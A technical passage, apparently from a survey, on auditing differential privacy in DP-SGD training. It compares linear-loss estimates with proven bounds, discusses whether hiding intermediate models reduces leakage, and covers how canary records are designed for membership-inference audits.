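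The proof goes as follows.

1. With constant gradients, the final model is the initial model minus the step size times a sum. The sum contains every gradient that entered a batch, plus the noise from all T steps.
2. Give the adversary the initial model and the batch membership of every record except the canary. Extra information can only help, so a bound that holds for this adversary holds for the real one.
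3. The adversary subtracts the other records' contributions. What remains is the noise plus k copies of the canary's gradient, where k is the number of batches that included it.
4. The noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between directions, so only the component along the canary's gradient helps. That component follows P or Q.

The bound is exact because a one-weight model in which every other record has zero gradient produces P and Q themselves. It is proven for linear losses but becomes an estimate when applied to a neural network.

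Calculating it takes a short program, which Steinke and colleagues print in an appendix. (The formula printed just before the code has an exponent of k on 1 − q where it should have T − k. The code is right. It also multiplies the noise by √T itself, although a comment in it suggests that the user should.)

### The final model against all the models

For long runs, both adversaries have simple approximate formulas. The canary enters about qT batches, so P is roughly a Gaussian with mean qT and variance Tσ² + Tq(1 − q). If q(1 − q) is small beside σ², the two distributions have nearly the same width, and dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

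μ(final model) ≈ qT / (√T·σ) = q√T/σ.

An adversary with all the models has the likelihood ratio 1 − q + qL at each step, where L = exp((2x − 1)/(2σ²)) and x is the projection. For small q, the logarithm of this ratio is about q(L − 1). Without the canary, L has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so over T steps the variances add up to Tq²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). In a test between two unit-variance Gaussians, the log-likelihood ratio has variance μ². Matching the two gives

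μ(all models) ≈ q√( T(e^(1/σ²) − 1) ).

Expanding the exponential gives 1/σ² + 1/(2σ⁴) + 1/(6σ⁶) + …, and the first term alone is the formula for the final model. The later terms measure the evidence in how the projections are spread over the steps, which is lost in the sum. These terms are small when σ is large and dominate when σ is small.

The ratio between the two values of μ depends only on σ. The last column shows ε for all models at δ = 0.00001 in a run where the final model has μ = 1, and therefore ε = 4.38.

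| σ | μ(all models) / μ(final model) | ε for all models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 4.7 |

The ratio is 1.02 at σ = 4, the value in the example from Abadi and colleagues. Hiding the intermediate models would add almost no privacy for that trainer, at least if the losses were linear.

The row for σ = 0.5 shows little more than the direction of the effect. Most of the variance of L comes from projections near 2C, which at σ = 0.5 lie four standard deviations from zero. Noise alone produces a projection that large about once in 32,000 steps. The Gaussian approximation needs many such steps, but a run of a few thousand usually has none. The formula's ε is therefore unreliable at low noise. An accountant that computes the curve numerically avoids this problem.

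### Why the estimate can fall as training goes on

The formula for the final model fails when the canary enters only a few batches. Steinke and colleagues plot the estimate at a sampling rate of 1% and σ = 0.5, and it falls and then rises as the number of steps grows.

| Steps | Expected uses of the canary | Standard deviation of the total noise | Linear-loss estimate | ε from μ = q√T/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
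| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5C | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 5C | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50C | 10.5 | 10.0 |

After one step, the canary has been used in only 1% of runs, but in those runs it shifts the weight by two standard deviations, and differential privacy at a small δ has to cover them. After 100 steps, the canary has typically been used once, and the noise from the other steps hides its effect. As the number of steps T increases further, the shift grows in proportion to T but the noise only in proportion to √T, so the estimate rises again.

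An adversary who sees every model keeps the evidence from the first step, so their ε stays at 3.0 or above however long training lasts.

The last column is also what a trainer would get by using the full dataset at every step instead of random batches, and raising the noise multiplier to σ/q to compensate. Steinke and colleagues use this as a second baseline and note that it usually gives a smaller ε than their estimate. The table shows that it approximates the exact calculation poorly when the expected number of uses is low. It is also a mistake to forecast the leakage of a long run from the estimate at its last step alone. If something made the model forget its earlier weights, the leakage would return to the higher value for a short run, and Steinke and colleagues build one of their counterexamples to the estimate this way.

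### Gradient canaries in sampled batches

Steinke and colleagues then tested whether attacks on real networks reach the estimate. They trained 1,024 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, half of them with the canary, though an appendix gives 1,000 with and 1,000 without. They used the training recipe that reaches 79% accuracy at a proven ε of 8. Like Nasr and colleagues, they converted the attack results into an ε by estimating only the noise multiplier, so the resulting ε depends on an assumed curve.

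The gradient canary was nonzero in only one coordinate, and the attack's score was its dot product with the final weights. Steinke and colleagues filled the rest of the batch with real CIFAR-10 images and tried σ = 1.1 with a 1% sampling rate and σ = 2.1 with an 8% rate, over a range of run lengths. The audited ε was well below the estimate and also below the proven bound.

Part of the shortfall is statistical. At σ = 1.1, a 1% sampling rate and 10,000 steps, the linear-loss estimate is about 4. Even an ideal attack tested on 512 models per world, with a Gaussian fit and a threshold midway between the means, would typically give about 2.8.

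They repeated the test with every other gradient set to zero. This required only the clipping, sampling and noise, not a network, so they could do 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without. The audit came close to the estimate at both a 1% and a 10% sampling rate. It fell short only for runs of very few steps, which they attributed to statistics. That explanation holds up. With one step and a 1% sampling rate, the canary is sampled in about 1,000 of the 100,000 runs. Even an attack that caught all of them with no false alarms would certify an ε of only about 5.5 from the logarithmic inequality.

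*Beyond Membership* has a matching result for datasets that differ by a replaced record. Its strongest adversary also sees only the accumulated total, with all other gradients at zero, but scores that total with the exact binomial mixture instead of using the raw sum as the score. Across 25,000 runs of 500 steps each, the audit results closely followed the upper bound for replacement.

In Steinke and colleagues' tests with natural data, planted inputs did better than planted gradients. The input attack used the final model's loss on the planted input. Its results were higher when the other training images were blank than when they were real, but stayed below the estimate in both cases. Earlier audits had found that planted gradients did better, but those gradient attacks had access to every model produced during training, which the loss attack did not need.

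### A canary inserted every 5 or 25 steps

Cebere and colleagues studied the same problem with a fixed schedule that the adversary knew. They inserted the canary at every step, every 5th step or every 25th step, and trained for 250, 1,250 or 6,250 steps respectively, so that the canary always entered 250 times. The rest of the setup matched their every-step audits, with σ = 4.

The proven ε is the same in all three cases, because an adversary who sees every model and knows the batches can ignore the steps without the canary. But with a gap between insertions, the audited ε from the gradient canary no longer reached the upper bound on either CIFAR-10 network, and the shortfall grew with the gap. It was still much higher than the ε from the attack based on a mislabelled record's loss.

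Cebere and colleagues attribute the drop to the noise that builds up between insertions. For linear losses, the canary shifts its weight by 250C in total, and the noise from 250k steps has a standard deviation of 4C·√(250k), so μ is 3.95/√k. The table gives the resulting ε at δ = 0.00001. The last column shows what the proof would give if each batch had included the canary at random with probability 1/k and the adversary did not know which batches those were.

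| Canary enters | Steps | All models, batches known | Final model, linear losses | All models, batches secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 250 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Every 5th step | 1,250 | 24 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Every 25th step | 6,250 | 24 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The second and third columns of ε are almost equal, which makes the benefit of hiding the models look smaller. Against an adversary who knows the batches, hiding the models appears to cut ε from 24 to about 3 when the canary enters every 25th step. But a trainer who samples at random and keeps the batches secret can already prove an ε of about 3.4 with all the models published. At this noise level, hiding the models and hiding the batches protect against the same thing, and doing both is hardly better than doing one.

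An auditor should therefore not read this gap as the privacy that an ordinary DP-SGD user would gain from deleting checkpoints.

The standard proof does not count the noise added between insertions as extra privacy protection. Cebere and colleagues explain that a canary could in principle bias the real gradients that follow it, so that later steps repeat its signal. Their canary can't bias those gradients, so it remains unclear whether the gap comes from a weak attack or a loose proof.

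### Why the two sets of audits disagree

Cebere and colleagues found the gradient canary much stronger than the loss-based attack on the final model, but Steinke and colleagues found it weaker. Both used real CIFAR-10 data and a canary concentrated in one weight, but their experiments differed in many other ways.

| | Cebere and colleagues | Steinke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batches with the canary | On a fixed schedule known to the adversary | Random and secret |
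| Noise multiplier | 4 | 1.1 or 2.1 |
| Training | Batches of 128, learning rate 0.01 | Recipe that reaches 79% accuracy |
| Score | Change in the weight since the start | Product of the canary and the final weights |
| Models per experiment | 5,000 | 1,024 |

Batch knowledge and random sampling can't be the main cause. With linear losses, fixed and random schedules give nearly the same μ for the final model, and the linear-loss estimate already allows for the sampling. The signal wasn't much weaker either. At 10,000 steps, Steinke and colleagues' setting with a 1% sampling rate has a μ of about 0.9, and Cebere and colleagues' longest runs have 0.79.

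*Beyond Membership* also provides evidence against sampling as the cause. One set of experiments fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained image model on 500 CIFAR-10 images for 500 steps, with sampling rates of 100%, 25% and 6.25%. The gradient canaries weakened as the rate fell but remained the strongest canaries tested, and their results exceeded the bound for adding or removing a record. At the lowest rate, the estimates were still rising at 2,500 models, so some of the weakening came from having too few models.

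But auditing the final model is somewhat easier when a record is replaced. The shift between the two worlds doubles, as in the every-step audits, but the evidence in the spread of the projections partly cancels because large values of either sign now occur in both worlds. The ratio between the two values of μ becomes σ√sinh(1/σ²), which is 1.08 at σ = 1 instead of 1.31.

The training recipe is a more likely explanation. In Cebere and colleagues' 250-step runs, the model stays near its starting point, where the losses are close to linear and so the gradients change little. A network that learns to classify 79% of test images correctly has moved much further, and the real gradients have had time to push a displaced weight back. This would also fit the results with the other gradients set to zero, where nothing could push the weight back and the canary's performance matched the estimate.

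The score may also matter. Cebere and colleagues and *Beyond Membership* both subtract the initial weight, while Steinke and colleagues describe a score computed from the final weights alone. If Steinke and colleagues' runs began from different random weights, that variation would have hidden part of the canary's effect on the final weights. The obvious test of either explanation is to run one team's attack under the other team's training recipe, which has not been done.

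The planted record's small gradient also weakened the loss-based attack in Cebere and colleagues' audits. Stronger planted inputs exist, including those that *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) obtains by optimising the record, so neither paper shows how the strongest planted inputs compare with the strongest planted gradients.

### Batch size, the proof and the estimate

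Steinke and colleagues used the estimate to question the standard advice to train privately with very large batches. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs (passes through the data), and fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, for two epochs on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations. For each batch size, they chose the noise to keep the estimate roughly the same.

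| Model | Batch size | Proven ε | Linear-loss estimate | Audited ε | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | 79.5% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 79.9% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 78.2% accuracy |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | Perplexity 24.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | Perplexity 24.2 |
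| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Perplexity 24.8 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.)

The estimate is flat by design, so the informative columns are the proven ε and the quality. As the batch shrinks, the proven ε more than triples for Gemma 2, while the quality hardly changes. Smaller batches mean a smaller q and more steps, and holding the estimate fixed requires less noise per step. With less noise, individual steps provide stronger evidence, so the bound for an adversary who sees every model rises quickly.

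This also explains why the gap is modest at a batch size of 4,096, where sixty epochs take only about 730 steps. The 2,500-step run discussed earlier had the same proven ε of 8 but needed more noise, and its final total would give an ε of about 7.5.

Steinke and colleagues conclude that larger batches "may not be necessary for better privacy". That is true for the final model if the estimate is right, but the audits can't confirm it. The audited ε stays near 2 in every row, which is consistent with a true ε of 2, 6 or 26.

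The language-model audits had little power to detect more leakage. The canaries were tokens (the units of text a model reads) that are in Gemma 2's vocabulary but never appear in PersonaChat, and the attack compared their entries in the model's embedding table before and after fine-tuning. Steinke and colleagues trained 128 models with and without the canaries, and with at most 128 models in each world, the logarithmic inequality can't certify an ε above about 3.5. They left the design of better canaries for language models to later work.

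### Using the estimate in place of a proof

Steinke and colleagues caution that "Heuristics cannot replace rigorous theoretical analyses." They propose the estimate as a forecast, which a trainer choosing a batch size or noise level can use to calculate roughly what an audit of the final model would find without running one. Their own experiments took about 60,000 GPU-hours. They also propose it as a target for audits and proofs. An audit that exceeded the estimate on a realistic network would reveal leakage that a linear model doesn't have, and a proof that matched it for some class of networks would justify adding less noise.

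Elsewhere, the paper goes further. It argues that very large proven values of ε are hard to justify, that the estimate allows "more grounded claims", and that to exceed it an attacker would have to break the linearity assumption in a practical setting, which is very difficult with current attacks on deep networks.

The evidence for that last point is weaker than it looks. The estimate describes the conditions under which known attacks work best, so one would largely expect them to fall below it whether or not a stronger attack exists. Several of those audits were also far from their own targets for other reasons, such as gradients that the training undid or too few models. The counterexamples prove that, for some losses, the final model can leak more than the estimate. Steinke and colleagues consider these losses contrived, and nobody has found a natural network that behaves this way, but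 no theorem rules one out.

A trainer is most likely to be tempted to report the estimate when the noise is low, because at σ = 2 or above it is barely smaller than the proven value. For the Gemma 2 model trained with batches of 512, the estimated ε is 6.0 and the proven ε is 26. An ε of 6.0 limits the change in an output's probability to a factor of about 400, while an ε of 26 allows a factor of about 200 billion. Only the proven value is a guarantee, and only it still applies if someone obtains the checkpoints. A trainer who reports the estimate should print the proven value beside it and state that the estimate assumes linear losses and a hidden training history.

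## Whether hiding intermediate models protects privacy in general

The linear-loss estimate is only a prediction, so a trainer who wants to promise a smaller ε for the final model needs a proof. Theorists have proved smaller bounds for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Others have constructed losses for which hiding the intermediate models gives no protection. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the convex proofs don't cover them, but ordinary networks may not behave like the constructed losses either.

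### How later noise hides an earlier step

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018). They compared a run that includes a given record with a run that doesn't, where the record enters a single step and moves the model by at most s. After that step, both runs apply the same updates because they share all the other records. The theorem requires every update to be a contraction, meaning it never moves two models further apart.

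The proof keeps track of how much of the gap between the two runs the noise still has to hide.

1. The record's step opens a gap of at most s.
2. A contraction leaves the gap no larger than it was.
3. The noise of one step, with standard deviation ν, can hide a part a of the gap. This adds a²/ν² to μ², as if the adversary had to tell apart two Gaussians whose means differ by a.
4. After r noisy steps, counting the record's own, the hidden parts must add up to s. Equal parts of s/r give the lowest total, which is r · (s/r)²/ν² = s²/(rν²).

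The final model therefore has μ of at most s/(ν√r), whereas an adversary who saw the model straight after the record's step would have μ = s/ν. (Feldman and colleagues state the bound as a Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions that equals αμ²/2 at order α for two such Gaussians.)

In DP-SGD the record shifts the sum of gradients by C and the noise has standard deviation σC, so μ = 1/(σ√r). With σ = 1 and 100 steps, μ = 0.1, as in the earlier example where the other records' gradients didn't depend on the model. Feldman and colleagues show that this example is the worst case, since no sequence of contractions leaks more than a sequence that leaves the gap unchanged.

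The protection doesn't require random or secret batches, but it is uneven. In a single pass through the data, the first record is hidden by the noise of the whole run, while the last is hidden only by the noise of its own step. Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing the run on public data so that later noise helps hide every private record.

A gradient step is a contraction, meaning that it never moves two models farther apart, if the loss is convex and M-smooth (its gradient changes at a rate of at most M) and the step size is at most 2/M. A convex loss has no separate valleys that could draw two nearby models apart.

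The theorem assumes that every gradient has length at most L. DP-SGD enforces a limit by clipping, which can break the contraction even when the loss is convex. For example, if a bowl-shaped loss is ten times steeper along one weight than along another, the clipped gradients of two nearby models can differ slightly in direction, so that the step moves the models apart. Logistic regression avoids this problem because each record's gradient always points along the same line and clipping only shortens it.

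### When the leakage stops growing

Ordinary training uses a record in many steps, and each use reopens the gap between runs with and without that record. Feldman and colleagues' bound for repeated use grows without limit as training continues. But *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proved that for convex, smooth losses, the true leakage levels off if the trainer keeps the weights inside a bounded region. The trainer does this by moving any model that leaves the region back to the nearest point in it after each step.

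Their bound on the Rényi divergence is, up to a constant factor,

α · (q²/σ²) · min{ T, Dn/(Lη) },

where D is the diameter of the region. Before the levelling-off point, this corresponds to μ of about q√T/σ, which is also the linear-loss formula for long runs. After Dn/(Lη) steps it stays constant. A record moves the model by at most ηL/n per step on average, so this is roughly the number of steps it would need to push the model from one side of the region to the other.

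The proof ignores everything before the last R steps and assumes that the two runs are then as far apart as the region allows, at distance D. Half of the noise in the last R steps hides that gap, and the privacy loss from this part falls as R grows. The other half hides the record's uses during those steps, and the privacy loss from this part rises as R grows. The two losses balance at R = Dn/(Lη).

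Altschuler and Talwar also prove a lower bound of the same form as the upper bound. In their example, the model has one weight confined to an interval, and every record has zero loss except one, whose loss is linear. The weight therefore follows a random walk that drifts only if that record is present. They call their characterisation tight up to constant factors, but the constant in the lower bound is 10⁻⁷, so an auditor could not use this result to show that a measured ε matches the proven one.

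The levelling-off also comes late. The step size η can be at most 2/M, and L is at most MD if each record's loss has its minimum inside the region, so Dn/(Lη) is at least n/2. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is at least 25,000 steps, ignoring the unknown constants. The 2,500-step runs in the audits above would end long before then, even if their losses were convex.

If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction, each update shrinks the gap by a fixed proportion, so old influence fades. Altschuler and Talwar show that the leakage then levels off after about 1/(ηm) steps, up to logarithmic factors, even without the bounded region. Adding a ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared weights, to the loss makes logistic regression strongly convex.

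Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, reached a similar result for strongly convex, smooth losses by a different method. In their analysis, a step that uses the record adds a fixed amount to the divergence, and a step that doesn't use it multiplies the total by a factor below 1. Suppose each pass through the data adds 1 unit and the other steps then halve the total. The total just after each use is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never passes 2, while composition would add a full unit per pass indefinitely. Their theorems cover batches made by shuffling and splitting the data, and fixed-size batches drawn afresh at each step. They find that the benefit of hiding intermediate models is large for slow training and small for a model that converges in a few passes.

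Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) weakens the smoothness condition but keeps convexity. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) adds noise once, to the function being minimised, instead of at every step. Its bound for a finite number of steps approaches the bound for the exact minimum as training continues.

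| Result | Loss | Other conditions | Bound for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Convex, smooth | Gradients at most L, step size at most 2/M | Falls as 1/√r after a single use |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Convex, smooth | The same, and a bounded region | Constant after about Dn/(Lη) steps |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Strongly convex, smooth | Gradients at most L, step size below 2/M | Constant after about 1/(ηm) steps |
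| Ye and Shokri | Strongly convex, smooth | Small step size, limited effect of one record on the gradient | Converges exponentially fast |
| *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis* | Convex, weakly smooth | Gradients at most L, a bounded region, enough noise | Uses the same two-part proof as Altschuler and Talwar |
| *Perturbed Objectives* | Strongly convex, smooth, generalised linear model | Second derivatives that change at a limited rate | Approaches the bound for the exact minimum |

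### Upper bounds without convexity

Altschuler and Talwar thought convexity was probably essential to a privacy-loss bound that stops growing as training continues. If a loss has two valleys, two models on either side of the ridge between them will move apart however close they start, so the contraction argument fails there.

Theorists have since found bounds that don't require convexity, but these rely on other restrictions. Cebere and colleagues describe one by Shahab Asoodeh and Mario Diaz (2023), which requires either a bounded region or a strong enough pull of the weights towards zero. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) assumes smooth losses on a bounded region. It cites *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, which doesn't require smoothness either but still assumes a bounded region.

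Two models in a region of diameter D can't be much more than D apart before the last step, and the noise of that step limits the privacy loss from a gap of D to μ = D/ν. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a bounded region is enough to keep the leakage from growing forever.

That constant can be very large. In Cebere and colleagues' CIFAR-10 audits with C = 1, the noise moved each weight by only about 0.0003 per step, so for a region of diameter 1 the simple argument gives a μ of about 3,200. Smoothness lets a proof spread the gap over more steps. If an update can stretch a gap by at most 1%, roughly the last 50 steps contribute, and μ falls to about 450. Composition over the whole 250-step run gives a much smaller μ, about 4. A region small enough to make a diameter-based bound useful would be too small to train in, and Cebere and colleagues call such conditions unrealistic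 for large non-convex models.

### A loss that remembers every step

Annamalai constructed a loss that rules out any bound holding for all losses. The model has a single weight, with η and C set to 1. The weight's units hold the latest step's noisy gradient sum, and its tens and higher digits hold a running total of the evidence about the canary. At each step, the other records' gradients carry out three operations.

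1. They read the weight by rounding it to the nearest 10. The rounded part is the running total, and the remainder v is the latest noisy sum.
2. They compute the log-likelihood ratio of v, the per-step score that the best full-state test uses.
3. They remove v from the weight and add its score, in hundredths, to the tens.

Suppose σ = 1, the sampling rate is 1%, and the weight is 342.6. Rounding gives 340, which represents a running total of 0.34, and leaves v = 2.6. The score for v is about 0.07, so the gradients subtract 2.6 and add 70. The weight becomes 410 plus the new step's noise, plus 1 if the canary is in the batch.

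The rounding removes each step's noise before the next step adds more, so the noise doesn't accumulate as it does with a linear loss. After the last step, the adversary applies the same calculation to θ_T and obtains the score S that an adversary with every intermediate model would compute, apart from small rounding errors.

The construction needs very large batches. Each record's gradient can have length at most 1, so storing a large number in the weight takes many records. A projection of 6 has a score of 1.23, and storing it takes more than 1,200 records. The trainer also samples the batch at random, so the number of records contributing to the weight varies. Annamalai used 10 billion records with the value 0, plus a canary with the value 1. At a sampling rate of 1%, a batch holds about 100 million records, and its size typically varies by only 0.01%.

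Annamalai ran the training 10,000 times, half with the canary, at proven values of ε of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The measured ε matched the proven value in every case. At σ = 0.5, a sampling rate of 1% and 1,024 steps, where a linear loss would leak much less from the final model, the error rates still almost exactly followed the curve for an adversary who sees all the models. He computed no confidence intervals, and some estimates slightly exceed the proven ε, so they are not rigorous lower bounds. This matters little here because the argument depends on the construction, and the runs only check that it works.

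### Penalties and malicious datasets

Neural networks have many weights, and Steinke and colleagues use them to store the training history. Their most extreme example has a linear loss and a specially designed penalty on the weights. Because the penalty depends only on the model, the trainer can apply its gradient without clipping. At every step, the canary's gradient enters the first weight, and the penalty's gradient shifts the contents of the weights along by one place, which frees the first weight for the next step. By the end, the weights hold the steps in order, so the final model can reveal what the sequence of models would have revealed.

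The trainer adds noise to every weight at every step, including the weights that hold old results, so shifting those results alone would not be enough. The stored values must also grow large enough that later noise doesn't matter, which is easy to arrange when the penalty's gradient has no limit.

A trainer might object that nobody would use such a penalty. Steinke and colleagues' malicious dataset partly answers this objection by using the other training records in place of the penalty. Those records' gradients are clipped, as in Annamalai's example, so the attack needs enough records to produce the same effect.

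They also give milder examples that refute the linear-loss estimate but not the standard bound. If the penalty is half the squared weight and the step size is 1, each step erases the old weight completely, so ε after 100 steps in the earlier table for σ = 0.5 would be 3.0 instead of 1.1. This penalty is convex, so even a convex loss can leak more than the linear-loss estimate predicts. This example does not contradict Altschuler and Talwar, whose bound holds only up to constant factors and whose closed formula applies only when σ is above about 11.

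### Large and small batches

Cebere and colleagues looked for the least protection that later steps could give to a canary used only once. Their model also has a single weight, and the canary enters the first step. If the weight then lies above C/2, halfway between its average positions with and without the canary, all the other records push it up with full force. If it lies below, they push it down. This is the ridge between two valleys that worried Altschuler and Talwar, placed where it separates the two worlds best. (The printed formulas in both this paper and Annamalai's have the opposite sign, since DP-SGD subtracts gradients. Reversing the sign of the loss gives the intended behaviour.)

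Cebere and colleagues ran up to 25 steps with batch sizes B from 1 to 16 and noise levels σ from 1 to 8, and compared the ε measured after the last step with the ε measured after the first. At B = 16, the two were equal for every σ. When the batch was small relative to σ, the measured ε fell and then settled at a positive value. If the other records' gradients were constant, it would fall towards zero as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. They conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no protection in general when batches are large relative to the noise, but may give some when they are small.

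Both measurements depend on fitting a Gaussian curve, and the fit is doubtful for this loss. After many steps, the final weight mainly reflects which side of C/2 it started on, so it is close to the one-bit mechanism for which the Gaussian formula greatly overstated ε.

The size of the error depends on how the noise is scaled at each step. Cebere and colleagues' model, as printed, divides the noise by B at every step except the first. With B = 16, the later noise is so small that the final weight still reveals almost exactly where the first step landed, even if the other records have no effect. A tight result under those conditions would be weak evidence about DP-SGD, which adds the same amount of noise at every step. The next table gives ε at δ = 0.00001 when the noise is the same size at every step. The third column ignores sampling error and applies the Gaussian formula to an attack that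 only checks which side the weight is on.

| Setting | All models | Final model, Gaussian fit | Final model, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 16, σ = 1, after 25 steps | 4.38 | 4.38 | 1.1 |
| B = 1, σ = 8, after very many steps | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the fit would make the audit look tight even though hiding the models had cut ε to a quarter. The plot Cebere and colleagues used to check the fit would barely have shown this, because they made it at σ = 4, where the curve of a one-bit mechanism is never more than about 3 percentage points from the Gaussian curve.

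Their conclusion about large batches still stands because Annamalai's loss supports it without a Gaussian assumption, but the threshold loss is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

Privacy leakage for small batches also has a positive floor, though it is lower than the measurements suggest. A random walk that is always pushed away from its starting region eventually stays on one side. With B = 1 and σ = 8, the weight ends up on the upper side in about 50.6% of runs with the canary and 49.4% of runs without it, and more training does not close this gap. Cebere and colleagues point out that, as a result, some machine unlearning methods, which try to remove a record's influence from a trained model by continuing noisy training without it, can't guarantee complete removal for non-convex losses.

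It is harder to say whether the gap above the floor is real protection or the result of a weak attack. Cebere and colleagues proved no upper bound for small batches. They checked that C/2 is the best threshold, but only for two steps and only against other thresholds, so a different loss might preserve more.

However, there is reason to expect some real protection. The other records can push the weight by at most B·C in total. A short calculation shows that in the step after the canary's, no loss function can use this push to widen the average gap between the two worlds by more than a fraction 0.8B/σ. For B = 1 and σ = 8 that is 10%, while adding noise a second time raises the standard deviation by 41%. This is not a proof, because an adversary could use more than the averages, but it makes it unlikely that a better-designed loss function would recover the whole upper bound in that regime.

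Cebere and colleagues call small batches a practically important case, but ordinary training has a much higher ratio of batch size to noise multiplier than the setting where their audits were tight. That setting used B = 16 and σ = 8, a ratio of 2, while their CIFAR-10 runs had a ratio of 32 and the 79%-accuracy recipe has a ratio above 1,000. Hardly any trainer could use a theorem that required batches smaller than the noise multiplier.

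### Ordinary networks

The constructed losses rule out any theorem that promises a smaller ε for the final model based only on DP-SGD's clipping, noise and random batches. Such a theorem must also assume something about the loss, the region of allowed weights or the batch size. The constructions don't show how much an ordinary network leaks, and Annamalai suggests that common losses, such as those of networks with standard activation functions, may have an unknown property that limits this leakage.

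A network would behave like his example only if the other records' gradients responded to a tiny displacement caused by the canary and preserved it strongly enough to overcome the noise, both of which would be unusual. The batch-to-noise ratio overstates the gradients' strength because it assumes that every record's whole gradient falls on the same weight. If the gradients were spread evenly across the weights of Cebere and colleagues' ResNet, their effect on each weight would be at most about a hundredth as large as the noise. Cebere and colleagues doubt that a real record could both produce the worst gradients and influence the other records' gradients in this way.

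There are reasons to expect that hiding intermediate models protects privacy, but they fall short of a proof. Gradients can concentrate on a few weights, and a displacement spread over many weights could draw a stronger response than a displacement of one. Early in training, when a network's course is least settled, a small push might also determine which region of weight space it ends up in. Nobody has found an ordinary network that stores its training history, or proved a useful bound that rules one out. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, the convex theorems can justify a smaller ε if the step size meets their conditions. For a neural network, the only proven ε of practical use is still the one that assumes the adversary saw every model.

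## Auditing with records that could be in a real dataset

People contribute records to a training set, not gradients, so to measure a contributor's risk, an auditor plants an input canary, lets the trainer's code turn it into gradients, and measures the finished model's loss on it. For neural networks, the lower bounds on ε from such audits are mostly far below the proven ε. Part of the gap arises because an input canary gives a weaker signal than a planted gradient, even though the same proof covers both.

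### How an input canary loses power

In the earlier worked example, a gradient canary of length C enters all 250 steps at σ = 15.8, so μ is 1 and ε is about 4.38. A planted record usually gives lower values of both.

One reason is that a record's gradient can be short, which also weakened Cebere and colleagues' mislabelled records. If the gradient's length averages half of C, ε falls to about 2.0.

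The gradient also changes direction as the model learns. In the extreme case, it would keep its full length but point at right angles to all its earlier directions at each step. The 250 pushes would then add up to a displacement of √250·C, or about 16C, instead of 250C. The noise along that displacement would still have a standard deviation of about 250C, so μ would fall to 0.06 and ε to about 0.2. An adversary who saw every model could test each push along its own direction and would still reach μ = 1, so a turning gradient weakens the attack only if the intermediate models stay hidden. Real records lie somewhere between this extreme and a gradient that never turns.

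The loss also measures the displacement only indirectly. A small displacement changes the final loss on the canary in proportion to its projection on the canary's gradient at the final model. If that gradient is at 60 degrees to the total displacement, the score contains half the signal and all of the noise, which halves μ again. An adversary with the weights could score the displacement directly, but would have to simulate the training to predict its direction.

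### Choosing the record

An auditor can limit these losses by planting a record whose gradient stays large and whose effect the other records don't undo. Modi and colleagues tried several such records on small convolutional networks with a proven ε of 10.

The simplest canary that could be in a real dataset is an ordinary image with a wrong label. Training on the other records teaches the model the right label, so the model's loss on the canary stays high unless it also trained on the canary.

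A blank image resembles no other record, so the rest of the data does little to change the model's loss on it. A blank input doesn't work in a fully connected network because it sends no signal through the network, so Modi and colleagues planted a random vector when they audited one on the Purchase shopping records.

An adversarial image starts as an ordinary picture, which the auditor alters in small steps until the model assigns it a chosen class.

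ClipBKD, a method by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, builds the canary along the direction in which the training images vary least (the singular vector with the smallest singular value). In logistic regression a record's gradient is proportional to its input, so this canary pushes the weights in a direction that the other records hardly affect. The rehearsed gradient attack on a quiet weight uses the same idea.

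The table gives the lower bounds on ε from 200 models in each world, with the Gaussian fit and with thresholds chosen on the same models.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Blank image | 0.46 | 3.71 |
| Adversarial image | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 3.46 |

ClipBKD is clearly the strongest on CIFAR-10. The ranking on MNIST is uncertain, because a blank image gave 2.45 instead of 3.71 in another of their experiments. The difference between the datasets is more reliable. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also planted a blank image at a proven ε of 10, with ordinary random initial weights, and got 3.41 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

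### Optimising the record through training

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, by Matteo Boglioni and three colleagues, replaces these hand-made recipes with a search that uses metagradients. A metagradient is the gradient of a finished model's performance with respect to something fixed before training, in this case the pixels of the planted images.

1. Start with 1,000 images from the dataset and split them at random into an "in" half and an "out" half.
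2. Train a small network without privacy on the ordinary data and the "in" half.
3. Subtract the model's loss on the "out" half from its loss on the "in" half.
4. Differentiate this gap through the whole training run, and change the pixels of all 1,000 images so as to make the gap more negative.
5. Repeat 500 times, with a new split, new initial weights and a new data order each time.

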